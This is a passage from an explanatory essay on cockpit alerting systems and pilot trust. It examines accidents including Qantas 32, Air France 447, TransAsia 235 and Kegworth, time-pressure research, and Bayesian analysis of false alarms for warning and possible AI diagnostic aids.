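The list also changed while they worked on it. The overheat procedure told them to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During that wait a fire warning appeared for a second or two, then the overheat message returned and the 30 seconds began again. They shut the engine down and tried one extinguisher twice, then the second twice, but no confirmation appeared. Later, some fuel procedures they had already completed came back because one of the steps had reset the fuel computer.

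The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the pilots decided to circle near Singapore while they dealt with the messages. They told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes. The ATSB says the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. Its reconstruction from recorded data shows that the crew reached the end of the message list after 36 minutes and then reviewed the aircraft's status for another seven. The fuel diagram alone stayed on the screen for eight minutes at a stretch.

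The list also made it harder for other information to reach the pilots. The airline sent them a message about the failures it could see from the ground, but they had time only to acknowledge it. Cabin crew tried to report the wing damage by emergency call, which sounds a horn in the cockpit. The pilots mistook the horn for another ECAM warning and cancelled it.

At one point the crew doubted ECAM because it showed a problem with the yellow hydraulic system, which runs off engines 3 and 4 on the right wing, although the damage was on the left. The pilots brought up the engine and hydraulic diagrams, discussed them and decided that ECAM was probably working properly, so they carried out the yellow system's procedure.

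The crew followed one doubtful procedure but, within the same hour, declined part of another that involved the fuel system. They had begun a fuel transfer as part of the engine-failure procedure, but while working through later fuel messages they chose not to start any more because they were unsure whether the system was intact. The second officer had also gone into the cabin and seen fuel streaming from the left wing, which gave the crew evidence that did not depend on the damaged wiring.

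Airbus told the ATSB that every message had corresponded to an actual condition of the aircraft. But the captain, Richard de Crespigny, argued in *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015) that some fuel and hydraulic checklists had followed incorrect logic because the equipment could not reliably distinguish a broken circuit from a reading of zero. Both accounts may be partly right, since a message can reflect a real fault even when its procedure does not suit the aircraft's state.

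The ATSB report also contains an example of bad data. Airbus found that a switch connecting the engine 2 generator to the electrical network had opened, as it should, but the monitoring system had registered it as closed. This prevented part of the network from regaining power, and Airbus planned a software change to correct the problem. An AI system that relied on the same monitoring would have received the same incorrect reading.

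The number of failures also complicated the landing calculation. Crew members entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight into a laptop program. For each failure, the program multiplied the landing distance by a factor that included a safety margin. If each margin had been 5% (an invented figure), the nine would have compounded to add 55%. The program calculated that the 4,000-metre runway was too short and returned no result.

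The crew then entered the aircraft's actual weight, 41 tonnes higher. The program applied the margin only once for overweight landings, and now calculated that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. A heavier aircraft therefore appeared to need less runway. The ATSB warned that such a result could lead another crew to delay landing or divert. Qantas 32 stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst, and nobody aboard was hurt.

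Unlike the 737 MAX crews, this crew had the advantage of a working autopilot and five pilots in the cockpit instead of two. The ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have handled the emergency in much the same way, but might have needed longer or had to drop tasks that were less essential.

### Air France 447: the cause was missing from the list

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals set off a cascade of failures. The ice blocked the Airbus A330's pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate airspeed. The aircraft had three probes, but all were exposed to the same ice, so having more than one gave little protection.

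The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections against a stall. The ECAM messages listed these consequences but did not show that the airspeed readings were unreliable. One line gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The computers had changed the control mode because they detected a pattern of readings typical of blocked probes, but the display did not show the crew this evidence of the cause.

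About ten seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the two co-pilots in the cockpit both remarked on the loss of speed information. But ECAM did not display the procedure for unreliable airspeed, so they had to remember it themselves, and neither called for it. The pilot monitoring read out the messages, turned on the wing anti-icing and switched the other pilot's display to a different data source. Switching sources prolonged the loss of valid speed on that display, because the original source was about to recover.

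Meanwhile the pilot flying had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning began. The crew never mentioned the stall, and all 228 people aboard died when the aircraft hit the sea.

According to the NTSB, the French investigators concluded that the crew could not quickly diagnose the blockage from the successive messages or connect the messages with the right procedure. In 17 comparable events, other crews rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and some found it hard to choose any procedure among so many warnings. The Air France pilots had practised for a loss of airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but the session produced no ECAM messages and so, like Boeing's tests, left out what made the real event confusing.

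A clearer message might not have saved the flight. The pilot flying made the first large nose-up inputs within seconds, before anyone could have read and discussed a diagnosis. In the comparable events, some of the crews first set a safe nose angle and engine thrust, which keep an aircraft flying without a speed reading, and then dealt with the cause.

The investigators recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for this situation. According to the NTSB, the recommendation was closed by February 2019, with the response rated "partially adequate".

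### The call for diagnostic tools

In the NTSB's view, the crews in the Air France 447 and 737 MAX accidents had plenty of alerts but no tool to help them identify the most effective response. An FAA team had already written in 1996 that secondary warnings could make it hard for crews on some aircraft to identify the primary failure, and that these crews needed better diagnostic tools.

In September 2019 the NTSB addressed seven recommendations to the FAA. Two of them asked it to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider all the alerts that might accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. Two others dealt with the cockpit itself:

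- **A-19-15** asks the FAA to develop design standards, with help from industry and human-factors experts, for diagnostic tools that make failure indications clearer and rank them better.
- **A-19-16** asks the FAA, once those standards exist, to require such tools on transport-category aircraft, the class that includes airliners.

Existing regulations required alerts to be intelligible when several occur together. The new recommendations go further, because a crew may understand every message and still not know which one to act on first. The recommendations do not mention AI, and a rule-based system could meet them. A tool would not always have to find the primary fault. The crew on the earlier Lion Air flight needed to know to use the cutout switches first, and could have landed safely without learning about the sensor.

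The NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to reply within 90 days, but its recommendations do not bind the FAA. Congress took up the same concern in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. From the end of 2022, the law barred the FAA from certifying new airliner types unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritise corrective actions. In December 2022, Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the law passed, including two further versions of the 737 MAX. In return, it required Boeing to give the MAX an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stick-shaker warnings.

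## Why trust matters most when there is no time to check

A diagnostic tool of the kind the NTSB recommended would give pilots a diagnosis, which they could check against their instruments if they had enough time. If they didn't, they would have to follow or ignore it without checking. This is the usual reason for thinking that trust matters most in an emergency, and it depends on how much time pilots have in one.

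### From seconds to hours

Some dangers, such as another aircraft or high ground ahead, give pilots only seconds to react. Pilots who need to abandon a take-off must do so before the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the remaining runway. If an engine loses thrust near the ground, a crew that mishandles it may have a minute or two. Many other failures happen high up in an aircraft that still flies well, so the crew has time to discuss them, as the Qantas 32 crew did while circling.

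To check a warning before acting on it, pilots have to notice it, read it, work out what it means and compare it with another source. Flight recorders show how long these steps took in two accidents in which the crew shut down the working engine.

### TransAsia 235: eighteen seconds, then two minutes

TransAsia Airways flight 235, a twin-engine ATR 72-600 turboprop, took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015 with 58 people aboard. The Aviation Safety Council's *TransAsia Airways Flight GE235* (2016), the official Taiwanese report, gives a second-by-second account of the flight. If one engine lost power at take-off, an automatic system on the aircraft would increase the other engine's power and feather the failed engine's propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag.

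Four seconds into the take-off roll, the pilot monitoring noticed that this system was not armed. The aircraft would leave the ground 18 seconds later, and the last chance to stop safely would come before then. The captain, who was flying, decided to continue. About seven seconds later the system showed as armed.

The crew had time to stop but not to find out why the system had not armed. The probable cause was poor soldering inside an electronic unit for engine 2, which investigators later examined under a microscope. A rule to stop whenever the system was not armed would have made the diagnosis unnecessary, but the airline had no clear written policy requiring this. Three weeks after the accident, Taiwan's regulator ordered airlines to put such a rule in their handbooks.

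At 1,200 feet, 37 seconds after lift-off, the system feathered the propeller of engine 2 without a command, probably because of the same faulty unit. A master warning came on, and the display showed the procedure for a flame-out of engine 2 at take-off. Three seconds later the captain disconnected the autopilot, and two seconds after that he said he would pull back engine 1. The pilot monitoring replied "wait a second cross check", but the lever had already moved.

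The pilot monitoring began the required check 22 seconds after the warning and by about 30 seconds had confirmed aloud that engine 2 had failed. The captain answered "okay" but left engine 1 at reduced power. By 46 seconds the crew had cut off fuel to engine 1. They realised after about a minute and a half that they had lost thrust on both sides, and began to restart engine 1 at roughly 400 feet. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Keelung River, killing 43 people.

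The check took less than ten seconds, but it came too late because the captain had started to act 17 seconds earlier. The wrong action created most of the time pressure. The aircraft could fly on one engine, so the crew could have had more than the two minutes that passed between warning and impact. Even with engine 1 throttled back, the aircraft kept climbing for half a minute after the warning. The Aviation Safety Council concluded that the crew could have prevented the accident by first stabilising the flight path, then identifying the failure and following the procedure.

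An instructor had already noted that the captain tended to rush through procedures without coordinating with the other pilot, and the captain had repeatedly struggled with engine failures in training. The crew had also skipped the briefing before take-off, which left them less prepared for a failure.

### Kegworth: nineteen minutes

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing through 28,300 feet between London and Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the official British account, describes heavy vibration and a smell of burning, a combination outside the pilots' training and experience. No alert appeared or sounded on the flight deck.

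The captain looked at the engine instruments but got no clear indication. He thought the smoke was coming forward from the cabin, and his understanding of the air conditioning led him to suspect the right engine. He asked the first officer which engine it was. The first officer began to say the left, then changed to the right. Nineteen seconds after the vibration started, the captain ordered him to throttle back the right engine, whose readings were steady.

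Within a second or two the shuddering stopped. The damaged left engine had stopped surging and settled at a slightly lower speed, but the pilots took the change as proof that they had found the fault. They did not shut down the right engine at once, because the captain wanted to see how it ran and radio calls interrupted the checklist. They closed the right engine's fuel valve 2 minutes 7 seconds after the vibration began.

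The aircraft flew on the damaged engine alone for the next sixteen and a half minutes, while evidence of the mistake was available. That engine's vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for about three more minutes and then settled a little above normal. Three cabin attendants and many passengers had seen signs of fire on the left. Many of these passengers were puzzled when the captain announced trouble with the right engine, but nobody told the pilots.

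After seven minutes the captain began to review what indications they had actually received. Air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, a lower altitude and a change of frequency, and the first officer then started the next checklist. He also spent two minutes trying and failing to program the flight computer for the landing.

The left engine lost power at 900 feet, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway. The crew tried to restart the right engine, but the aircraft hit the ground 54 seconds later, beside the M1 motorway. Of the 126 people aboard, 47 died.

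| Time since the first sign of trouble | TransAsia 235 | Kegworth |
|---|---|---|
| First move against the working engine | 5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| A pilot confirms which engine has failed | About 30 seconds | Not before that engine lost power |
| Crew shut down the working engine | 46 seconds | 2 min 7 s |
| Crew realise they have no thrust | About 1 min 30 s | 18 min 44 s |
| Impact | About 2 minutes | 19 min 38 s |

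The Kegworth crew had ten times as long as the TransAsia crew but never completed a check. Radio calls, checklists and flying by hand took up much of that time, so the length of an emergency is a poor measure of how long a crew has to think.

### What startle and time pressure do to judgement

Both captains acted within seconds of a shock. In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues distinguish startle, a reflex set off by something abrupt and intense, from surprise, a response to a mismatch between what a person perceives and what they expected. They note that in a cockpit a startle nearly always brings surprise with it. Either can interrupt a task, make it harder to reassess the situation, or lead pilots to make inappropriate control inputs.

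Surprise also affects where pilots look. PsyPost reported on a simulator study of 22 general aviation pilots, whose experience ranged from 15 to 2,050 flight hours. Each faced two stalls and two engine failures, with advance notice of one of each. The unannounced events disrupted the instrument scan that pilots would normally use to check a warning.

Duchevet and colleagues built an assistant, FOCUS, to help a pilot flying alone recover from being startled. The cockpit lighting brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle to guide the pilot's breathing, and a wristband vibrates like a calm heartbeat. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, and if the pilot neglects an important reading for too long, a coloured box appears around it. The system is meant to detect startle by itself, but an experimenter did this in the trials.

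In an A320 simulator, five professional pilots flew an approach during which lightning struck the aircraft and disconnected the automation. On scales from 1 to 10, they rated their startle at 7.0 on average and their surprise at 7.6. Three of them also flew a take-off in which cargo shifted and pitched the nose up. They found this milder, with average ratings of 3.7 for startle and 5 for surprise.

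The pilots had little attention to spare for help. Several found it difficult to follow the breathing light while dealing with the failures, and none noticed the wristband. None found the display of their own physical state useful, because they couldn't attend to it once the emergency began. The boxes were more successful. One pilot noticed a change of speed only when a box appeared around the reading. However, the eye tracker sometimes failed to register that a pilot had looked at a reading, so the red box stayed on, and some pilots found the growing number of boxes confusing. A trial of five pilots with 20 minutes' training cannot show how well FOCUS works, but it illustrates how little a startled pilot may take in.

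Time pressure can have its own effects even without a shock. In *Quantifying the effects of time pressure on pilot situation awareness error*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated an engine fire during take-off. Participants had to hold the correct altitude and diagnose the fire under low, medium or high time pressure, while the researchers recorded their eye movements, how pressed they felt and how strongly they believed in their decisions. The study models two effects of pressure on situation awareness, which it calls information filtration (people take in less) and decision acceleration (they decide sooner). Simulations based on the model came within 5% of the experimental results, which is a measure of the model's fit and not of the size of the effects.

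### Following AI advice against the clock

The closest evidence on AI advice comes from outside aviation. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to choose medicines for imaginary aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so on its own it would have averaged 0.70.

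In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw no clock. The other half saw two clocks, one counting down the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is without time pressure and the second is with it. The last column shows how often people chose the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

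| Help from the AI | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66, 0.51 | 86, 44 | Not applicable |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 0.77, 0.74 | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79, 0.76 | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice at the start followed poor advice much more often. Their overall scores barely fell, however, while the scores of people without AI dropped sharply, from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI itself scored 0.70, so following it offered only a slight advantage without time pressure but a much larger one when time was short. Following the AI more often was therefore partly sensible, even though it led people into more of its errors.

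The figures do not show that people trusted the AI more, because they may have had less time to find a better medicine. An inferior medicine was also easy to accept, since a quick check would show that it worked. Some people in a hurry would have picked the same one without the AI's help.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in this kind of agreement. People who had worked against the clock kept up the same pace after it disappeared. Cao and colleagues, whom they cite, found that giving people less time to reconsider an answer after seeing the AI's advice usually made them rely on it less. A person who has already committed to an answer may stay with it when rushed, as the TransAsia captain did when the other pilot named the correct engine.

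Participants who followed poor advice most in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, with or without time pressure. The less compliant half of the participants scored higher than both the AI and unaided people, but the more compliant half did not reliably do so.

Unlike an airline crew, the puzzle-solvers had no training in the task, and nobody's life depended on the result. All the information they needed was correct and on one screen, so checking was easier for them than it would be for pilots with failed sensors.

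### The argument in four steps

With the time budgets and the experiments in view, the case for saying that trust matters most in an emergency runs as follows:

1. The crew often cannot check a warning before they must act.
2. When several systems have failed, the crew has fewer sound instruments to check it against.
3. If the crew does not check a warning, they follow or ignore it on the strength of trust they formed earlier.
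4. The wrong choice may be irreversible.

If all of this is true, misplaced trust is most dangerous in an emergency. In routine flight, a pilot who trusts a poor system usually has time to notice and correct the mistake.

### Crews that could have checked

Kegworth and TransAsia 235 suggest that crews facing an irreversible choice can still have time to check. The TransAsia check took less than ten seconds, and the Kegworth crew had many minutes. Code7700, a training website for pilots, argues that very few situations in a modern airplane call for immediate action and that the Kegworth pilots panicked. The claim of panic is one pilot's interpretation, but Trimble also found that the crew reacted prematurely and contrary to their training.

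Sometimes crews have no time to check. Most pilots respond to a terrain alert within two seconds, and nobody can verify a terrain database that quickly. Nor could the TransAsia crew have traced a faulty solder joint during the take-off roll. For engine failures and most system faults, however, the evidence suggests that crews often do not check even when they could. They may feel more rushed than they are, have no attention left, or believe they already know the answer. The professional pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message, for example, had other indications available.

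Designers cannot solve the problem with a faster diagnosis alone, because time is not the only obstacle. A captain who moves the wrong lever after five seconds needs something that slows the decision down, such as a second pilot's confirmation before the lever moves. In the puzzle experiment, the more compliant people scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice first. When they had to answer before seeing it, they scored 70% but took longer.

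### When a second instrument adds nothing

In some multiple failures, the instruments a crew would use to check a warning are also unreliable. On the 737 MAX flights, one bad sensor corrupted several of the captain's displays, and on Air France 447 ice affected all three airspeed probes. But at Kegworth and on TransAsia 235, instruments that could have identified the failed engine were working.

The value of a second source depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system identifies the failed engine correctly 60% of the time in a multiple failure. The crew then checks a gauge with its own sensor, which points to the correct engine 90% of the time. If the two agree, the chance that they are right is 0.6 × 0.9 divided by (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), or about 93%. But if the gauge uses the same sensor as the AI and repeats its errors, the two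 will always agree and the chance stays at 60%, even though their agreement would still reassure the crew.

Independent checks can come from sources other than the instrument panel. At Kegworth, the best evidence was the left engine itself, which passengers could see through the cabin windows. The second officer on Qantas 32 got similar evidence by going to look at the wing. An AI system would not have such information unless someone entered it.

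Pilots commonly test a diagnosis by acting on it and watching how the aircraft responds, but the response can mislead them. At Kegworth, the shuddering stopped after the pilots acted on a mistaken diagnosis. This seemed to confirm the diagnosis and probably made a further check seem less necessary.

### What decides the response besides trust

Even when a crew has not checked a warning, their trust in the system makes little difference if a procedure fits the situation and they follow it. Airlines train pilots to climb at a "pull up" warning whatever they think of it, and since 2015 ATR crews in Taiwan have had a rule for a take-off system that fails to arm.

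Crews do not always follow the procedure they are given, however. The display showed the TransAsia crew a procedure for the correct engine, but the captain acted before anyone had carried out its first step. Nothing suggests that the captain distrusted the display, and he may never have taken in the message. The Kegworth crew had no warning to trust or distrust, and their captain relied partly on a belief about where cabin air came from.

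Both accidents therefore show what happens when pilots act on an unchecked belief, whatever its origin, but neither shows misplaced trust in a machine. An AI system that identified the wrong engine with high confidence could produce the same kind of belief. Even if the system had identified the correct engine, the pilots might not have acted on it, just as the crew of TransAsia 235 did not act on the display.

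When no procedure fits, earlier experience can still affect how much a pilot trusts a warning. The vibration gauge at Kegworth may be an example. Older gauges had sometimes shown spurious vibration from other sources, and the newer type in the 737-400 filtered much of this out. A pilot who carried over a low opinion of the old gauges would have given the new one too little weight, however accurate it was. Swaroop and colleagues made their AI's first two recommendations correct because earlier research had found that people who see an AI make mistakes at the start tend to distrust it afterwards.

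Trust may form in training and routine flight, but it has its largest effects in an emergency. A pilot may form an opinion of a system over hundreds of uneventful flights, each of which would have ended the same way even if the pilot had held a different opinion. A designer or airline that wants to change how a crew responds in an emergency still has to do most of that work beforehand, since a startled pilot cannot study how a system reaches its answers. Duchevet and colleagues also suggest doing this work in training, but add that building up trust there and then relying exclusively on the assistant in a crisis "seems dangerous".

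### Mistakes the crew cannot undo

A crew can easily reverse throttling back an engine, and can reverse shutting one down if they have enough height and time to restart it. The Kegworth crew could have tried to restart the right engine at any point in those sixteen minutes, but they didn't discover that they needed it until 900 feet. A crew can therefore reverse a mistake only if they notice it soon enough, and unquestioned trust makes them notice it later.

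Such mistakes are rare but kept happening. A 1998 industry review, which the Aviation Safety Council summarises, covered accidents and serious incidents in which crews mishandled a single, otherwise harmless engine malfunction. There were about three such accidents a year on revenue flights and two more during training. In half of the turboprop events where the crew shut down an engine, they shut down the wrong one, and half of those errors happened on training flights.

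The review included only events that crews had mishandled, so its findings do not mean that crews choose the wrong engine half the time. It found that crews dealt correctly with the vast majority of malfunctions. But the accident rate per departure had stayed about the same for many years while engines became much more reliable. Crews had fewer malfunctions to deal with, so they must have been mishandling a larger share of them.

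### How good the system is

One objection remains even if every step of the argument holds. It may matter more that the system is right than that the crew trusts it. A simple formula helps to compare the two. Let *p* be the chance that the system's advice is right, *q* the chance that the crew would be right without it, and *f* the chance that they follow it. If they do not check the advice, and their own judgement is no worse in the cases where the system is wrong, their chance of making the right choice is

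*f* × *p* + (1 − *f*) × *q*

Suppose a crew would be right 70% of the time unaided (all figures here are invented). If a warning system is right 95% of the time, raising the crew's compliance from 50% to 90% improves their chance of a correct choice from 82.5% to 92.5%. If the system is right only 60% of the time, the same increase in compliance lowers that chance from 65% to 61%. More trust helps here only if the system is right more often than the crew, and it makes no difference if the two are equally accurate.

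If the crew follows the system 90% of the time, replacing the 60% system with the 95% one raises their chance from 61% to 92.5%. This is a far larger gain than any change in trust achieves in this example. But the improvement also depends on trust, because a crew that never followed the advice would gain nothing from a better system.

The formula also shows that without checking, the crew is just as likely to follow the system when it is wrong as when it is right. A good check helps the pilots tell the two cases apart, so their initial opinion of the system matters less.

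Trust therefore matters most in emergencies only when the crew does not check the advice, no procedure determines the response, and there is too little time left to undo a mistake. It then makes the most difference where the system is much better or much worse than the pilots' own judgement. A cascade of failures close to the ground, with conflicting checklists, could meet all these conditions. A single engine failure with a practised procedure should not, although on TransAsia 235 the captain's haste turned one into an emergency with no time left.

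## False alarms, missed failures and the credibility of a warning

A crew that cannot check a warning has to judge it by what they know of the system, especially how often its alerts are true. Even if a system detects 99% of failures, most of its alerts may be false, because serious failures are rare and the system has thousands of trouble-free hours in which to raise a false alarm.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

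Signal detection theory sorts a warning system's responses into four outcomes. When a fault exists, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. When no fault exists, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. Pilots and engineers also speak of nuisance alerts, where the condition is real but the crew does not need the alert, such as a warning about an aircraft they are already watching.

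Evidence of a fault is usually a matter of degree, so designers must choose a threshold at which the system alerts the crew. In an invented example, vibration readings average 2 units on healthy engines and 5 on damaged ones. Each set of readings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one reading in 100 comes from a damaged engine.

| Alert above | Damaged engines detected | Healthy readings that cause a false alarm | Chance that an alert is true |
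|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 98% | 16% | 6% |
| 4 units | 84% | 2.3% | 27% |
| 5 units | 50% | 0.13% | 79% |

Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. To reduce both, engineers need evidence that better distinguishes damaged engines from healthy ones, such as readings from a second sensor or readings that software has adjusted for the engine's speed. Machine learning might help by combining many readings.

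The best alert threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is also why it is rational to obey a doubtful "pull up" warning. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should alert the crew whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. A system designed this way may well produce mostly false alerts, even though each one is justified by the calculation. But the calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the crew's response to later alerts.

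### The chance that an alert is true

Bayes' rule gives this chance. Let *b* be the chance that the fault arises in any one flight hour, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *a* the chance of a false alarm in an hour without the fault. A share *d* × *b* of all hours then brings a true alert, and a share *a* × (1 − *b*) brings a false one. The chance that an alert is true is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

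*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *a* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a fault arises once in 100,000 flight hours, and a system detects it 99% of the time but raises one false alarm per 10,000 hours. (These figures and those in the calculations that follow are invented.) In ten million hours, the fault arises 100 times. The system detects it 99 times, misses it once and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only 9% of its roughly 1,099 alerts are true.

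Perfect detection would raise the share of alerts that are true to only 9.1%. For that share to reach 90%, the system could give only 11 false alarms for its 99 true alerts in ten million hours. That is roughly one false alarm per 900,000 hours, or one-ninth as often as the fault itself.

In routine flight, silence is much more dependable than an alarm. The system misses the fault once in ten million hours, so a crew that hears no alarm for an hour and assumes the fault is absent will almost always be right. This is mostly because the fault is rare. Even a system that never sounded would be wrong in only 100 of those ten million hours.

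Keeping false alarms rare is harder for a system that monitors many faults, because the false alarms for each fault add up. If a system monitored 100 faults and each produced one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the crew would get a false alarm every 100 hours on average. If each produced one per 900,000 hours, the crew would get one every 9,000 hours.

### A second alert

The effect of further alerts is easier to follow using odds. Before any alert, the odds that the fault has arisen in a given hour are 1 to 99,999. An alert multiplies these odds by *d* divided by *a*, which is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900. The new odds are about 0.099 to 1, which is the same 9% probability.

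If a second alert of the same quality comes from an independent source, it multiplies the odds of a fault by 9,900 again, to about 980 to 1, or a 99.9% chance. If the second alert is based on the same faulty sensor as the first, it adds no evidence, and the chance stays at 9%.

A second alert is much weaker evidence of a real fault if even a small share of the two systems' false alarms have a common cause. Suppose that one in ten of the first system's false alarms comes from something that also sets off the second system, such as a brief loss of electrical power. The second alert then multiplies the odds of a real fault by only about 9.9, and the chance that the fault is real is about 50%. A crew that assumed the two systems were independent would put that chance at 99.9%.

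### When an emergency is already under way

An earlier failure changes how likely a warning is to be true. After an engine has burst and thrown fragments through the wing, the chance of a hydraulic leak may be one in ten instead of one in 100,000. If the warning system still works as well as before, a leak alert that would probably have been false in cruise is now true 99.9% of the time.

However, the fragments may also have damaged the sensors. Suppose the system now detects only 80% of leaks and gives a false alarm in 20% of cases where there is no leak. An alert is then correct about 31% of the time. The absence of an alert is also less reassuring, because the chance of a leak is still 2.7%, or about one in 37, compared with one in ten million in routine flight.

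The Qantas 32 crew doubted ECAM's message about the yellow hydraulic system. They could not have judged from ECAM's record in routine flight whether the explosion had done more to make faults likely or to make the messages unreliable.

### How crews respond to unreliable alarms

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to the next alert or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, Cafarelli and Hansman (1998) studied this effect by testing three false-alarm rates with US Air Force pilots in a high-fidelity F-16 simulator. The pilots flew combat and non-combat missions with a missile-warning sensor that offered two levels of automation.

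As the false alarm rate rose, the pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. They also reacted more slowly to its alerts, though this slowing seemed to weaken at the higher rates, and more missiles hit their aircraft. Yet even pilots who expressed little trust preferred to keep some automation on. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks and to the extreme difficulty and danger of the task. The pilots' preference for less automation may have been a mistake, because in these scenarios they survived more often with the higher level.

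Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that US Air Force pilots quickly learned to "tune out" ground-collision warnings, or switched the equipment off, because so many of the warnings were a nuisance. Pilots may have rejected these warnings, but not missile warnings, because they can often see the ground for themselves and have few other ways of detecting a missile.

False alarms and misses have asymmetric effects. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. Two more groups had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these aids caught all 40 failures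 but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to respond after a true alert | 0.91 (no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Agreed with true alerts | Not applicable | 96% | 93% | 100% |
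| Agreed with false alerts | Not applicable | Not applicable | 35% | Not applicable |
| Agreed with correct silence | Not applicable | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreed with mistaken silence | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5% |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with a perfect aid, and longer than those with no aid. They still accepted 93% of true alerts, apparently after checking the gauge. Misses had no such effect on compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts at once, which was justified because all of its alerts were true.

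The false alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence, although this aid never missed a failure. Students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert came, but they seem to have kept glancing at it, judging by their joystick error before any alert. It averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. The average for the miss-prone aid was 182, which was not significantly different from 243. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, recorded eye movements in an experiment with simulated drones. According to Dixon and colleagues, it also found that frequent false alarms drew attention away from other tasks and towards the raw readings.

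Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice a false alarm at once but may discover a miss late or never, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole system is poor. This may be only part of the explanation, because Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, cite evidence that people make less use of an aid prone to false alarms even when both kinds of error look and sound alike.

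In the student experiment, the gauge failed in half of the trials, so 40 of the false-alarm group's 72 alerts (56%) were true. Failures are much rarer on an airliner, so almost all alerts from a system with the same false-alarm rate would be false. Misses might also do more harm in an aircraft, where one undetected failure can be fatal and no message tells the crew afterwards that they overlooked something.

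According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people may also keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it. Continued use therefore does not show that a warning system helps, so developers need to compare crews who have one with crews who don't.

### Ground-proximity warnings

Early ground-proximity warning systems produced the cry-wolf effect in airline service. According to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, they gave crews from a few seconds to perhaps 30 seconds of warning, and many of the warnings were false. Crews tended to ignore them or lose time deciding whether they were valid.

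The equipment still saved lives. The aviation writer Spenser describes a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft in working order that crews flew into the ground, but also accidents in which the cockpit recording showed the crew deliberately ignoring a timely warning. False alarms can reduce the benefit of a warning system even when it is much better than having none.

Look-ahead systems with terrain databases reduced the problem but did not end it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority examined warnings from April 2005 to March 2006 and estimated that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones, according to FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots*. About one warning in eight was therefore genuine, which is close to the 9% in the worked example.

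The authority feared that crews would hesitate, and earlier research had found that pilots often did. But its own recorded flight data contained 54 of the most urgent warnings, of which it judged 12 genuine, and in all 12 the crew reacted well within the expected time. Twelve cases are few, but the later figures from Darby also show quick reactions, with pilots most often responding within two seconds. Training pilots to respond automatically seems to keep them complying even when most warnings are unnecessary.

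Few pilots could have learned from experience how reliable the system was. The authority expected about 26 urgent warnings per million flights, so a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career would receive 0.4 on average, and even fewer genuine ones. Airline pilots must therefore get their beliefs about these warnings largely from training and from other pilots.

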